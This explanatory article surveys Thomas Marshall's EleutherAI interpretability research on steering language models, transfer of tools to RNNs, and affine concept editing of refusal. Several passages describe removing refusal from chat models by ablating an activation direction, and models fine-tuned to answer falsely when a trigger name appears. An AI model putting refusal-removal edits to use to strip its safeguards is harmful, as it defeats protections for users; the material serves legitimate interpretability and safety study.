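# Thomas Marshall's interpretability research on refusal and recurrent language models

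## Who is Thomas Marshall, and what has he worked on at EleutherAI?

Thomas Marshall researches interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between input and output. He has co-authored two papers on language models with colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute. Both papers use steering, which changes a model's behavior by editing its internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it.

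Most language models are transformers, which use all the earlier text to produce each new token (a word or piece of a word), so the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. A recurrent neural network (RNN) instead carries a state of fixed size from token to token. In the earlier paper, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried several interpretability tools designed for transformers on two recent RNN designs, Mamba and RWKV, and found that most of the tools worked. The AAAI conference, a large general meeting on artificial intelligence, published a version in its AI alignment track in April 2025 under a slightly different title, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

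Marshall is the first author of the later paper, *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), which is about refusal, a model's habit of declining certain requests. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose proposed affine concept editing (ACE), a way to set how strongly a model's internal state expresses a behaviour, and tested it on ten models. Marshall gave EleutherAI as his affiliation on both papers and also listed Manifold Research on the refusal paper.

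Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023. EleutherAI says it has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its stated mission includes making sure people outside a handful of companies can study large models. Steering research needs this access, since an outsider cannot edit the internal state of a model that runs only on a company's servers.

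EleutherAI's *Staff* page currently lists Nora Belrose as head of interpretability and Gonçalo Paulo as a member of the team. Marshall is not on the page. This is weak evidence about his position when he wrote the papers, because the institute works mainly through its Discord server, where it does not distinguish strongly between employees, volunteers and people from other institutions. He appears to have made no separate public statements on AI safety, so his known views are those he and his co-authors argue in the two papers.

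### Activations and directions

A language model does its work on lists of numbers. At each layer, and at each token position, it computes a vector called an activation; in Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, that vector has 4,096 entries. The layers do not overwrite one another's results. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

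Here h_ℓ is the vector that enters layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what that layer computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is a convenient place to intervene, because a change to the sum at one layer carries forward to all later layers. Mamba and RWKV also have a residual stream, which is one reason tools made for transformers might work on them.

Many interpretability methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If refusal corresponds to a direction r, then the further an activation v lies along r, the more strongly the model is representing refusal at that moment. We can compute how far v lies along r with a dot product, r · v / ‖r‖², where ‖r‖ is the length of r.

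That formula is a linear function of v, so it must return zero when v is the zero vector. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so its zero can fall elsewhere. For example, converting metres to feet is linear because one only multiplies, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is affine because one multiplies by 1.8 and then adds 32, so 0°C is 32°F. Marshall and colleagues point out that earlier work on the hypothesis mostly left it unclear which kind of function a "linear representation" is. This doesn't matter when one only asks whether one activation expresses more refusal than another, but it does when one wants to remove refusal and has to decide which value counts as none.

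### Difference in means and contrastive activation addition

To steer along a direction one must first find it. The simplest recipe, and the one behind both of Marshall's papers, is the difference in means. Collect examples in which the model shows a behaviour and examples in which it does not, record the activations at a chosen layer, average each group, and subtract:

r = r⁺ − r⁻

where r⁺ is the average with the behaviour and r⁻ the average without it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, whatever they share (the topic, the format, the language) mostly cancels, and what remains is the difference the behaviour makes.

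Good pairs of examples make the cancellation work. For the RNN paper, Paulo and colleagues used two-option multiple-choice questions that Nina Rimsky and colleagues had assembled in 2023, covering seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (accepting correction or modification). One question is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language, as its makers would like. The researchers run two copies of the prompt through the model, one ending in the letter for "yes" and the other in the letter for "no", and record the activation at that letter, which is the only difference between the two texts.

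Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues also introduced, takes the resulting vector and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations as it generates text:

v' = v + αr

The original activation is v, the edited one is v', and α is a number the experimenter picks. When α is zero, nothing changes. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it away. In the RNN experiments, α was usually between −3 and 3. The same α may not have the same effect in two models. Rimsky and colleagues had rescaled their vectors to a common length, but Paulo and colleagues chose not to, because typical activations differ considerably in size between models and vectors of equal length do not have equal effects.

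A made-up example with two-number activations shows how CAA works and where it falls short. Suppose the refusing examples average (5, 2) and the compliant ones (2, 2), so that r = (3, 0). A harmless question produces the activation (2, 4). Adding r once gives (5, 4), which is as far along the refusal direction as the average refusing example, so the model will probably refuse. If a harmful request's activation is already (5, 1), adding r once moves it to (8, 1), well beyond typical values. Setting α to zero leaves it at (5, 1), and the model still refuses. The same α produces different amounts of refusal for the two prompts because CAA shifts an activation without regard to where it started. Marshall and colleagues count this among the method's main limitations, and ACE is their attempt to control where the activation ends up instead of how far it moves.

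### Sparse autoencoders and the sparsify library

Difference in means can find only behaviours that a researcher has already named and gathered examples of, and it produces a single direction that doesn't show how the model computes the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues list a version of this limitation in the RNN paper, where they note that they did not try tools that break a model's internal mechanism into parts. Much of EleutherAI's other interpretability work has tried to do this, and its main software for it is a code library called sparsify. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to May 2024, when it was called "sae". Ecosyste.ms' *eleutherai/sae issues and pull requests*, which covers the project's first 45 entries, doesn't link Marshall to any particular part of the code.

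The old name stands for sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few features, also called latents, chosen from a very large set. Its encoder scores how much of each feature the activation contains, and its decoder adds the chosen features back together. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as text in French or a mention of a legal contract. The SAE learns the features without labels, so researchers work out after training what each one responds to.

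Without some limit on how many features may be active at once, the network could rebuild its input perfectly and still teach nobody anything. One common approach adds an L1 penalty to the training objective, a charge proportional to the total strength of the active features. This discourages activity but controls the number of active features only indirectly, and it also pushes down the strength of the features that ought to be active. The library instead follows Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, whose first author is the Leo Gao who co-founded EleutherAI, by then at OpenAI. Their k-sparse autoencoder fixes the number outright:

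z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes a score for every feature from the activation x. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. If the scores are 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 1.7 and 0.9 and k is 2, TopK keeps only 3.1 and 1.7, unchanged. The decoder then builds the reconstruction x̂ from the remaining scores, and training adjusts the weights to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. EleutherAI's *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, the library's documentation, calls TopK a "Pareto improvement" over the L1 penalty, meaning that it makes some things better and nothing worse. The library's developers do not plan to support L1.

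EleutherAI has released SAEs for Llama 3 8B with an expansion factor of 32, which means 32 features for every entry in the activation, or 131,072 per layer. A sample training command for the same model sets k to 192. An SAE with both settings would describe each token using about one in every 680 of its features.

Training an SAE takes a great many activations. Most SAE libraries run the language model over the training text once, save the activations to disk and train from the saved copy. Sparsify instead runs the language model on each batch of text, uses the activations for one training step and discards them. This saves a lot of storage, since at two bytes per number, a single layer of Llama 3 8B produces about 8 terabytes of activations per billion tokens, and all 32 layers produce 32 times that. The drawback is that sparsify has to run the language model again for every new training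 run, so comparing ten values of k takes ten times as much language model computation as it would with saved activations. EleutherAI acknowledges the trade-off and lists caching as a feature it would like to add. The design is better suited to training and releasing one set of SAEs for a big model than to tuning settings on a small one.

### Transcoders and skip transcoders

An SAE breaks an activation into parts and reconstructs the same activation from them, so it can describe what a model is representing at some point but not how the model got there. A transcoder has nearly the same structure, but it is trained to predict the output of one component of the model from that component's input. The component is usually the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. The transcoder makes its prediction through a few active features, so each feature amounts to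 a small rule, with a condition on the input and a contribution to the output. Researchers can chain these rules across layers into a circuit, a step-by-step account of how the model reached an answer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders this way on the Qwen-3 models, with 163,840 features in each transcoder.

Squeezing a whole MLP through a handful of features loses something, and transcoders sometimes reconstruct their target less accurately than SAEs do. The skip transcoder adds a direct path around the bottleneck:

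f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The first term is the ordinary transcoder, in which W₁ and b₁ score the features, TopK keeps the k largest scores, and W₂ turns them into an output. The new term, W_skip x, multiplies the input by a matrix and adds the result directly to the output, bypassing the features. Together with the constant b₂, it forms an affine function of the input. This function can capture the roughly affine part of the MLP's behaviour, leaving the sparse features to model the rest. W_skip starts at zero, so the transcoder learns during training how much to use it.

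Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) proposed the skip transcoder and ran the main comparison between transcoders and sparse autoencoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, which Marshall did not co-author. They trained both on the same model and data, and found the transcoders' features significantly more interpretable. The skip connection improved reconstruction without lowering the interpretability scores. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), a later study that trained skip transcoders on a small model with 135 million parameters, gives this combination as its reason for preferring them. That study scored features with fuzzing, a test in which a language model reads an explanation of a feature and passages with some words highlighted, then judges whether the highlights fit the explanation. A good score means that a short description captures when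 the feature is active, but it is not evidence that the feature does anything important in the model.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders and SAEs in a transformer whose correct features are known, because each MLP output is built by combining K vectors from a fixed dictionary. The transcoder did better on every metric in every configuration, including K at 4 and at 16 and two other ways of enforcing sparsity, with three random seeds for each. It did so even though an SAE of matching size could in principle have recovered the dictionary exactly, and even though the transcoder has the harder task, since it must predict the MLP's output without seeing it, while an SAE is given the vector it must reproduce. The transcoder's lead also did not depend on its having the same form as the MLP it was imitating. Experiments on a purpose-built model cannot measure how large the advantage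 would be in an ordinary language model, but these make it unlikely that the 2025 result was an accident of one sparsity setting. They also suggest that training to imitate a computation recovers the model's real features better than training to copy its result.

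## Do interpretability methods built for transformers work on recurrent networks?

Each attention layer in a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token it processes. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the text. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query vector with all the stored keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. Mamba and RWKV have no KV cache, so information from earlier tokens can reach later ones only through a fixed-size state.

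Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write the update in a Mamba layer schematically as

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, s_t is the state and y_t is the output. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t sets what the new token adds to it, and C_t sets what the layer reads out from it. D_t passes some of the input directly to the output. In Mamba, the update depends on the current token, so the layer can keep information from some tokens and discard it from others. Before this step, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it.

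An RWKV layer has two blocks. The time-mixing block carries the state and uses a form of linear attention, a variant of attention that takes less compute and needs no growing cache. The channel-mixing block does roughly what the MLP does in a transformer. The state is a vector in version 4 of RWKV and a set of matrices in version 5.

Paulo and colleagues expected CAA, the tuned lens and linear probes to work on RNNs because these tools don't need attention. They work on the residual stream, which RNNs also have. The researchers also guessed that RNNs might be easier to steer, since an RNN compresses what it retains of the text into a state that can be edited directly. They left out StripedHyena 7B, another alternative to the transformer, because some of its layers use attention.

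The project was Belrose's idea. Paulo ran the Mamba experiments and trained all the tuned lenses, and Marshall ran the RWKV experiments. The third test, on models that give false answers, used no RWKV model, so Marshall's experimental work was mostly on steering.

### Steering with activations

The steering test compared two pairs of models. Mamba 2.8b and BTLM 3b, a transformer, were a close match because both were pretrained on the same dataset and Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same chat data. They also fine-tuned RWKV-v5 7b on that chat data, but compared it with Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's own chat model. A difference between RWKV and Llama could therefore come from either their training or their architecture.

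For each of the seven behaviours, the researchers steered at one layer at a time and measured the change in the probability of choosing the answer that matched the behaviour. They reported results for the layer with the largest effect, usually one in the middle of the network. Because they chose the layer after seeing the effects, the results are best cases for all four models.

The effects were still moderate. The largest shift in Mamba was about 0.15, on survival instinct, which would move it from choosing an answer half the time to choosing it 65% of the time. The largest in BTLM was about 0.2, on hallucination. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama on some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. But Llama's larger responses were erratic, and a bigger multiplier did not always produce more of the behaviour. RWKV's were steadier,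 with positive and negative multipliers pushing in consistent directions across layers. A small, predictable response may be more useful for controlling a model's behaviour than a large, unpredictable one. Marshall later returned to refusal in RWKV with affine concept editing.

### Steering with the state

To steer through the state, Paulo and colleagues computed the difference-in-means vector from the state instead of the residual stream. A Mamba layer has two states, one in the convolution and one in the recurrence above.

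Adding this vector to the state changed behaviour in both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Steering with both the state and the activations usually worked slightly better, but for every behaviour the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state edit to activation steering slightly reduced the response. The researchers attribute this to activation steering already changing the state, which is computed from the activations.

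In their abstract, Paulo and colleagues write that the compressed state makes it possible to improve some of the methods. Their results support this only for CAA, and only weakly. The lens and the probes read only the residual stream, so they did not use the state. The gain in steering was small, and part of it may have come from making a larger total edit. In their conclusion, they write more cautiously of "some evidence".

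State steering has a practical advantage over CAA, which adds its vector at every token the model writes. Because a state persists, one edit just before the response can be enough. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV-v5 7b for a story about dogs and added a state vector built from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English". With a multiplier of 0.5, the model wrote a story in French about a dog. With a vector for text-message style and a multiplier of 2, the whole story was "U ok?". Paulo and colleagues chose these examples and gave no success rate, but the examples show that a single edit to the state can affect a long stretch of text.

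### The tuned lens

Each layer of a language model adds to the residual stream, so one can think of the network as revising a guess about the next token as it goes. A lens decodes the guess partway through. The older logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, pretends that the remaining layers do nothing:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm[h_ℓ] W_U

LayerNorm rescales the activation h_ℓ, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This works poorly if early layers represent things differently from the last one. Belrose and other colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct for that with a learned affine map at each layer:

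TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the constant b_ℓ until the decoded guess is as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

Paulo trained tuned lenses for Mamba models of three sizes (790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters) and for RWKV-v4 3b. These models and the Pythia transformers used for comparison were all trained on the Pile, a large text collection. Paulo measured perplexity, which is lower when the decoded prediction gives the actual next token a higher probability. As in transformers, the tuned lens had clearly lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

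Mamba's logit lens had much higher perplexity than RWKV's in early layers, though the two were similar later on. This is because Mamba has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end. In the first few layers the activation is still close to the input token's vector, so the lens decodes that token instead of a prediction of the next one. At every size, Mamba's tuned lens also had higher perplexity than the others at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues suspect that this too comes from tied embeddings, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

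### Models that answer falsely on cue

In the third test, Paulo and colleagues checked whether a probe can find the right answer inside a model that has learned to give a wrong one. They repeated an experiment that Alex Mallen and Belrose had run on transformers in 2023, fine-tuning Mamba 2.8b and BTLM on eleven yes-or-no tasks, including arithmetic, sentiment classification and science questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Mallen and Belrose called such models "quirky".

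The researchers trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob. This mimics cases where people can check an AI's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true example than to a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

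They also tried to detect when the model was in its Bob mode. They collected the probe outputs from every layer, fitted a bell-shaped distribution to those from the easy Alice examples, and measured how far each new example lay from it. Here AUROC is the chance that a hard Bob example lies farther from this distribution than a hard Alice one.

| Probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, BTLM |
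|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Two of these numbers differ from the paper's summary table, which gives 0.52 for BTLM's logistic regression on contrast pairs and 0.82 for Mamba's anomaly score with linear discriminant analysis. The task-by-task results in Paulo and colleagues' extended version average 0.71 and 0.79, respectively. The difference matters most for contrast pairs, where the summary table makes Mamba's lead look five times as large as it was.

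The probes did slightly better on Mamba and the anomaly detector slightly better on BTLM, but scores varied widely between tasks. On Mamba, the difference-in-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment but about 0.5 on modular arithmetic and squaring. Perhaps these small models could not do the arithmetic, so they held no right answer for the probe to find. Without those two tasks, the probe's average rises from 0.78 to 0.84 on Mamba and from 0.75 to 0.80 on BTLM. Much of Mamba's deficit in anomaly detection came from language tasks. With logistic regression, Mamba's detector scored 0.60 on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), while BTLM's was perfect. On addition, both scored above 0.95.

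Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, failed in the same way on both architectures, with its score falling to 0.54 when its training examples included Bob's contexts as well as Alice's.

### What the residual stream misses

Paulo and colleagues concluded that transformer interpretability tools largely work on RNNs "out-of-the-box". Later work supports this for tools that read or edit the residual stream, but has also found a good deal in the recurrent state that those tools miss.

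Wang and Reid built a lens for the recurrent state itself. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change at one point in the network alters the final layer on average, and uses this to translate an activation or a state into words. They tested whether it could recover concepts that a model needs to reach an answer but never outputs. For example, answering which country borders the US state where the Space Needle stands requires identifying the landmark's location as Seattle. At one layer of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of the landmark's name to the end of the question. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 partway through, then came back.

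The tuned lens transfers to Mamba but gives a partial view. Across six kinds of task, the state lens recovered more of Mamba-2's intermediate concepts than the logit lens, the tuned lens or a Jacobian lens on the residual stream. On order of operations in arithmetic, the state lens scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the residual Jacobian lens scored 0.460. But the state does not contain everything. In a question about the month whose birthstone is emerald, "May" became readable only in the residual stream.

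Wang and Reid also steered both places, which makes their study the closest check on the 2024 finding about additivity. Where a model was about to name, say, Canada as an example of a country, they tried to make it name Brazil. With a as the direction for the old word, b as the direction for the new one, and both of length one, their edit was

x' = x + |x · a| (b − a)

Because of the absolute value, the edit pushes from the old word towards the new one whatever the sign of x · a. An attempt counted as a success if the new word entered the model's top five predictions.

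| Model | Attempts | State only | Residual stream only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 446 | 290 | 417 | 426 |
| Mamba-2 | 335 | 258 | 291 | 333 |
| Mamba-3 | 728 | 662 | 713 | 677 |
| Nemotron-3.5 (hybrid) | 621 | 489 | 605 | 621 |

Random edits of the same size to the state succeeded at most 17 times in any model. So editing the state alone is enough to steer these models, which are newer than those of 2024. Adding a state edit to a residual edit helped in three models and hurt in Mamba-3. Residual edits alone already succeeded so often that there was little room for improvement, except in Mamba-2, where the gain was largest. On harder questions that required the model to use the new concept instead of just naming it, editing only Mamba-3's state produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 cases, and making both edits produced it in none. These results are consistent with Paulo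 and colleagues' conclusion that the two edits overlap, and they show that the edits can also interfere with each other.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) needed more adaptation. In Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, each token adds a matrix to the state. An ordinary SAE feature is a vector, so it cannot replace that matrix. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained features with the same matrix shape and replaced one of the model's own updates with a feature. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, this disturbed the final prediction less than deleting the update did. The figure was 88.1% for a small Mamba-2, but replacement was no better than chance in RWKV-7 and in a Qwen3.5 model five times larger than the smallest. Young also steered the smallest Qwen3.5 model by writing chosen directions into its state, and believes this is the first such intervention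 in a recurrent layer. Two years earlier, Paulo and colleagues had steered Mamba and RWKV through their states, but they used an average difference between whole states rather than a direction calculated for a particular word.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used steering to improve the performance of seven Mamba-like models. Multiplying selected activations by a constant raised benchmark scores by 8.27% on average, which they attribute to widening a bottleneck. But in the smallest Mamba, their procedure selected 668 of 768 candidate subspaces, so the result is stronger evidence that rescaling helps than that information passes through a few narrow channels.

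### Circuits and hybrid models

Other researchers have since tried the circuit-level tools that the 2024 paper left out, and here the tools have transferred better than the findings.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models from scratch to recall which value went with which key in a list. They then corrupted the key in the list and restored the original activation at one position at a time to see where the information had gone. In transformers, restoring the activation at the value fully recovered the right answer. An earlier layer had copied the key's identity to the value next to it, where a later layer could look it up, a mechanism known as induction. In the largest Mamba, restoring the activation at the value left the probability of the right answer at about 5%, while restoring it at the final query brought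 the probability back to 90%. Mamba linked key to value with its short convolution and retrieved the result with its recurrence, all within one layer. It could not learn the task without the convolution.

An earlier paper, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), found more in common between the architectures. It trained SAEs on a small Mamba and a small Pythia transformer, and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature that was active on the most similar text. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, so changing the architecture reduced the similarity only slightly more than changing the seed. The experiment gave similar results on RWKV. The paper also found induction circuits in Mamba much like those in transformers, although Mamba often writes a token's information into the state one position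 late because of its convolution. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes the same shift in models trained on a recall task. It also found that the pairs stored in the state become recognizable only after one projects the state onto the vocabulary.

Causal tracing, which restores activations to find where a model retrieves a fact, also works on Mamba. Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau applied it to Mamba in 2024. Tools that read attention weights can't be used directly, since Mamba has none. *LaTIM* (2025) provides a substitute by splitting Mamba's computation into contributions from each earlier token. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, how to trace a cause through a long series of state updates is still an open question.

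Many recent open models, including Qwen3.5, Granite 4.0 and Falcon-H1, combine recurrent layers with some attention, the kind of design that Paulo and colleagues excluded. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two parts separately in Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1. They had a model read some text, erased either its KV cache or its recurrent state, and then asked a question. With only the KV cache, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items, and with only the recurrent state they kept none. By contrast, an instruction to answer in a certain language kept 70–80% of its effect with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the KV cache. When the researchers combined the cache from one text with the state from another, the model took its facts from the first text and its language from the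 second at least 99% of the time. This may help explain why one edit to RWKV's state was enough to turn a dog story into French.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found in *Who Asks, Who Answers* that recurrent layers play a part in looking things up. In Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, the recurrent layers just before a key attention layer build the query that it uses to search the text. Copying these layers' output at the last token from one prompt into another made Qwen3.5-9B answer the first prompt's question in 97–99% of cases. This is compatible with the study by Afendulev and colleagues, who erased only the state left over from the earlier text. The recurrent layers still processed the question normally, so they could still build a query.

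## How does affine concept editing work, and how does it differ from erasing a direction?

Affine concept editing (ACE) is a correction to directional ablation, which deletes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues used ablation to switch off refusal in a range of open chat models. Their direction r was the difference in means between activations on harmful and harmless instructions, and the edit was

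v' = v − proj_r(v)

where proj_r(v) = (r · v / ‖r‖²) r is the part of v that points along r. The edited activation has no component along r, and everything perpendicular to r stays the same.

In online comments, Arditi gave a "rough mental model" of when to ablate a direction. Some features, such as sentiment, seem continuous, and steering works well in both directions. Refusal seems more like a switch. Adding the direction turns it on, but to turn it off, ablating the direction makes more sense than subtracting a multiple of it.

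Ablating r assumes that refusal is off when an activation has no component along r. Marshall and colleagues object that nothing justifies this assumption, since typical activations are often far from the origin (the zero vector) and the typical level of most behaviours in a network is not "none". Also, because r and −r lie on the same line, ablating refusal and ablating compliance are the same edit, and the formula doesn't determine whether the model will refuse or comply afterwards. Where ablation did produce compliance, a zero component along r presumably happened to correspond to compliance in that model.

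### Deriving ACE

ACE measures from a reference point v₀ instead of the origin. Any activation is the reference point plus a displacement, and the displacement has one part perpendicular to r and one part along it:

v = v₀ + (the part of v − v₀ perpendicular to r) + αr

The number α is the degree to which the activation expresses the behaviour:

α = r · (v − v₀) / ‖r‖²

It is zero at v₀ and not, in general, at the origin, so it is an affine function of v. To give α a new value, one subtracts the activation's component along r, puts in the reference point's component, and adds the desired amount of r:

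v' = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(v₀) + αr

Here α is the new value, which the experimenter picks. The length of r sets the size of one unit of α. Marshall and colleagues determine this length and the reference point's position along r by specifying what the edited activations should average at two values of α. At α = 0 they should average r⁻, the mean of the examples without the behaviour, and at α = 1 they should average r⁺, the mean of the examples with it.

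The terms v − proj_r(v) contribute nothing along r. At α = 0, then, the edited activation's component along r is proj_r(v₀), which must equal proj_r(r⁻). At α = 1 the component is proj_r(r⁻) + r, which must equal proj_r(r⁺). Subtracting one condition from the other gives r = proj_r(r⁺ − r⁻). Since r already points along r⁺ − r⁻, this means r = r⁺ − r⁻, and the formula for ACE is

v' = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(r⁻) + αr

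So one can't rescale r as Rimsky and colleagues did for CAA. The averages match completely only for prompts like those used to compute r⁺ and r⁻. For other prompts, the component along r will match, but the rest of the average may differ.

Earlier methods use some of these terms. CAA keeps v and αr, and ablation keeps v − proj_r(v). According to Marshall and colleagues, Arditi's group restored refusal by adding r after ablation, which is ACE without the proj_r(r⁻) term. An early version of that group's method induced refusal by setting the component along r to its average on harmful prompts, which is the same edit as ACE at α = 1 if r⁺ is the harmful average.

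### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and that r⁻ = (4, 1) and r⁺ = (6, 1), so r = (2, 0). The table shows the result of each edit for two prompts, with activations (5, 3) and (7, 2).

| Method | Edited activation | From (5, 3) | From (7, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, α = 1 | v + r | (7, 3) | (9, 2) |
| Directional ablation | v − proj_r(v) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Ablation plus r | v − proj_r(v) + r | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
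| ACE, α = 0 | v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(r⁻) | (4, 3) | (4, 2) |
| ACE, α = 1 | v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(r⁻) + r | (6, 3) | (6, 2) |

The first number is the position along r, which averages 4 in compliant examples and 6 in refusing ones. Ablation sets it to 0, overshooting the compliant average by twice the distance between the two averages. Adding r back only brings it to 2, still below the compliant average, even though this is meant to make the model refuse. Later layers may not work properly on activations so far from the usual range, and Marshall and colleagues found that ablation made one RNN produce nonsense. But if r⁻ has almost no component along r, ablation and ACE at α = 0 are almost the same edit, which could be why ablation works well on some models.

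CAA leaves the two prompts in the earlier example at different levels. Marshall and colleagues call steering standardized if a given parameter value produces the same degree of the behaviour whatever the prompt. They also require that a value of 1 produce the behaviour and a value of 0 its absence. CAA meets neither condition. If we ablate the direction and then add αr, α = 0 gives whatever the model does near the origin. In ACE, α = 0 corresponds to the average level in the examples without the behaviour.

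Treating refusal as the behaviour and compliance as its absence is only a convention. Swapping them in ACE replaces α with 1 − α and changes nothing else. Standardization is not always desirable, and CAA may be better for someone who wants to make a model slightly more cautious while still letting its response depend on the prompt.

The algebra guarantees only the activation's position along r at the edited layer. The two prompts in the example still differ in their second number, and later layers might use that number, or other information, in ways that affect whether the model refuses. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether ACE standardizes refusal.

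### Why use the difference in means?

Two EleutherAI results from 2023 help explain why ACE uses this direction. First, *LEACE*, by Belrose and five colleagues, proves that activations contain no linearly readable information about a concept exactly when every class has the same average activation. Having no linearly readable information means that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess.

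If the class averages are equal, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess. For the usual loss functions, which are convex, replacing each activation with its class average cannot raise the classifier's expected loss. When those averages are equal, the replacement gives the classifier the same input every time, so its loss cannot be lower than that of the best constant guess. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier can improve on the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the direction of the difference. For a yes-or-no concept, removing the difference in means is therefore both necessary and sufficient.

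The second result is about steering when a researcher's labels don't quite match the concept that the model uses. For example, labels for "true" and "false" might reflect human misconceptions. In a post on EleutherAI's blog, Belrose supposed that the model computes its own concept from an activation v with a linear function, β · v + c, where β is unknown. He assumed only that this function predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. Then β · r must be positive, because otherwise the function's average output would be no higher on the positive examples than on the negative ones. So adding r always moves the function's output in the intended direction.

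No other direction has this guarantee, so the difference in means is the best direction in the worst case. For example, if r = (2, 0), β could be (1, −5), which gives β · r = 2. Adding the vector (0.8, 0.6), which points roughly the same way as r, would then change the model's reading by 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, the opposite of what the researcher wanted.

This is a good argument for steering along r, but it doesn't determine how far to steer. If β · r is positive but tiny, adding r once would hardly matter. The result also doesn't support ACE's choice of r⁻ and r⁺ as the levels for 0 and 1, and it doesn't apply if the model reads the concept nonlinearly.

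### How LEACE compares with ACE

Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the activations:

v' = v − W⁺PW(v − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all activations, with and without the behaviour. The matrix W whitens the data by rescaling and mixing the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P then picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. LEACE subtracts the result from the original activation.

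For a yes-or-no concept, and if the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, the formula simplifies to something that looks much more like ACE:

LEACE: v' = v − [r · Σ⁻¹(v − μ) / (r · Σ⁻¹r)] r

ACE: v' = v − [r · (v − r⁻) / (r · r)] r + αr

ACE and LEACE both move an activation only along r, and both are affine, so neither gives the origin a special role. One difference is the reference point, which is μ for LEACE. If half of the examples are refusals, μ lies halfway between r⁻ and r⁺. In the worked example μ is (5, 1), and if Σ were the identity matrix, LEACE would set both prompts to 5 along r, as ACE does at α = 0.5. This midpoint is good for erasing information but bad for control, because a model halfway between refusing and complying could do either.

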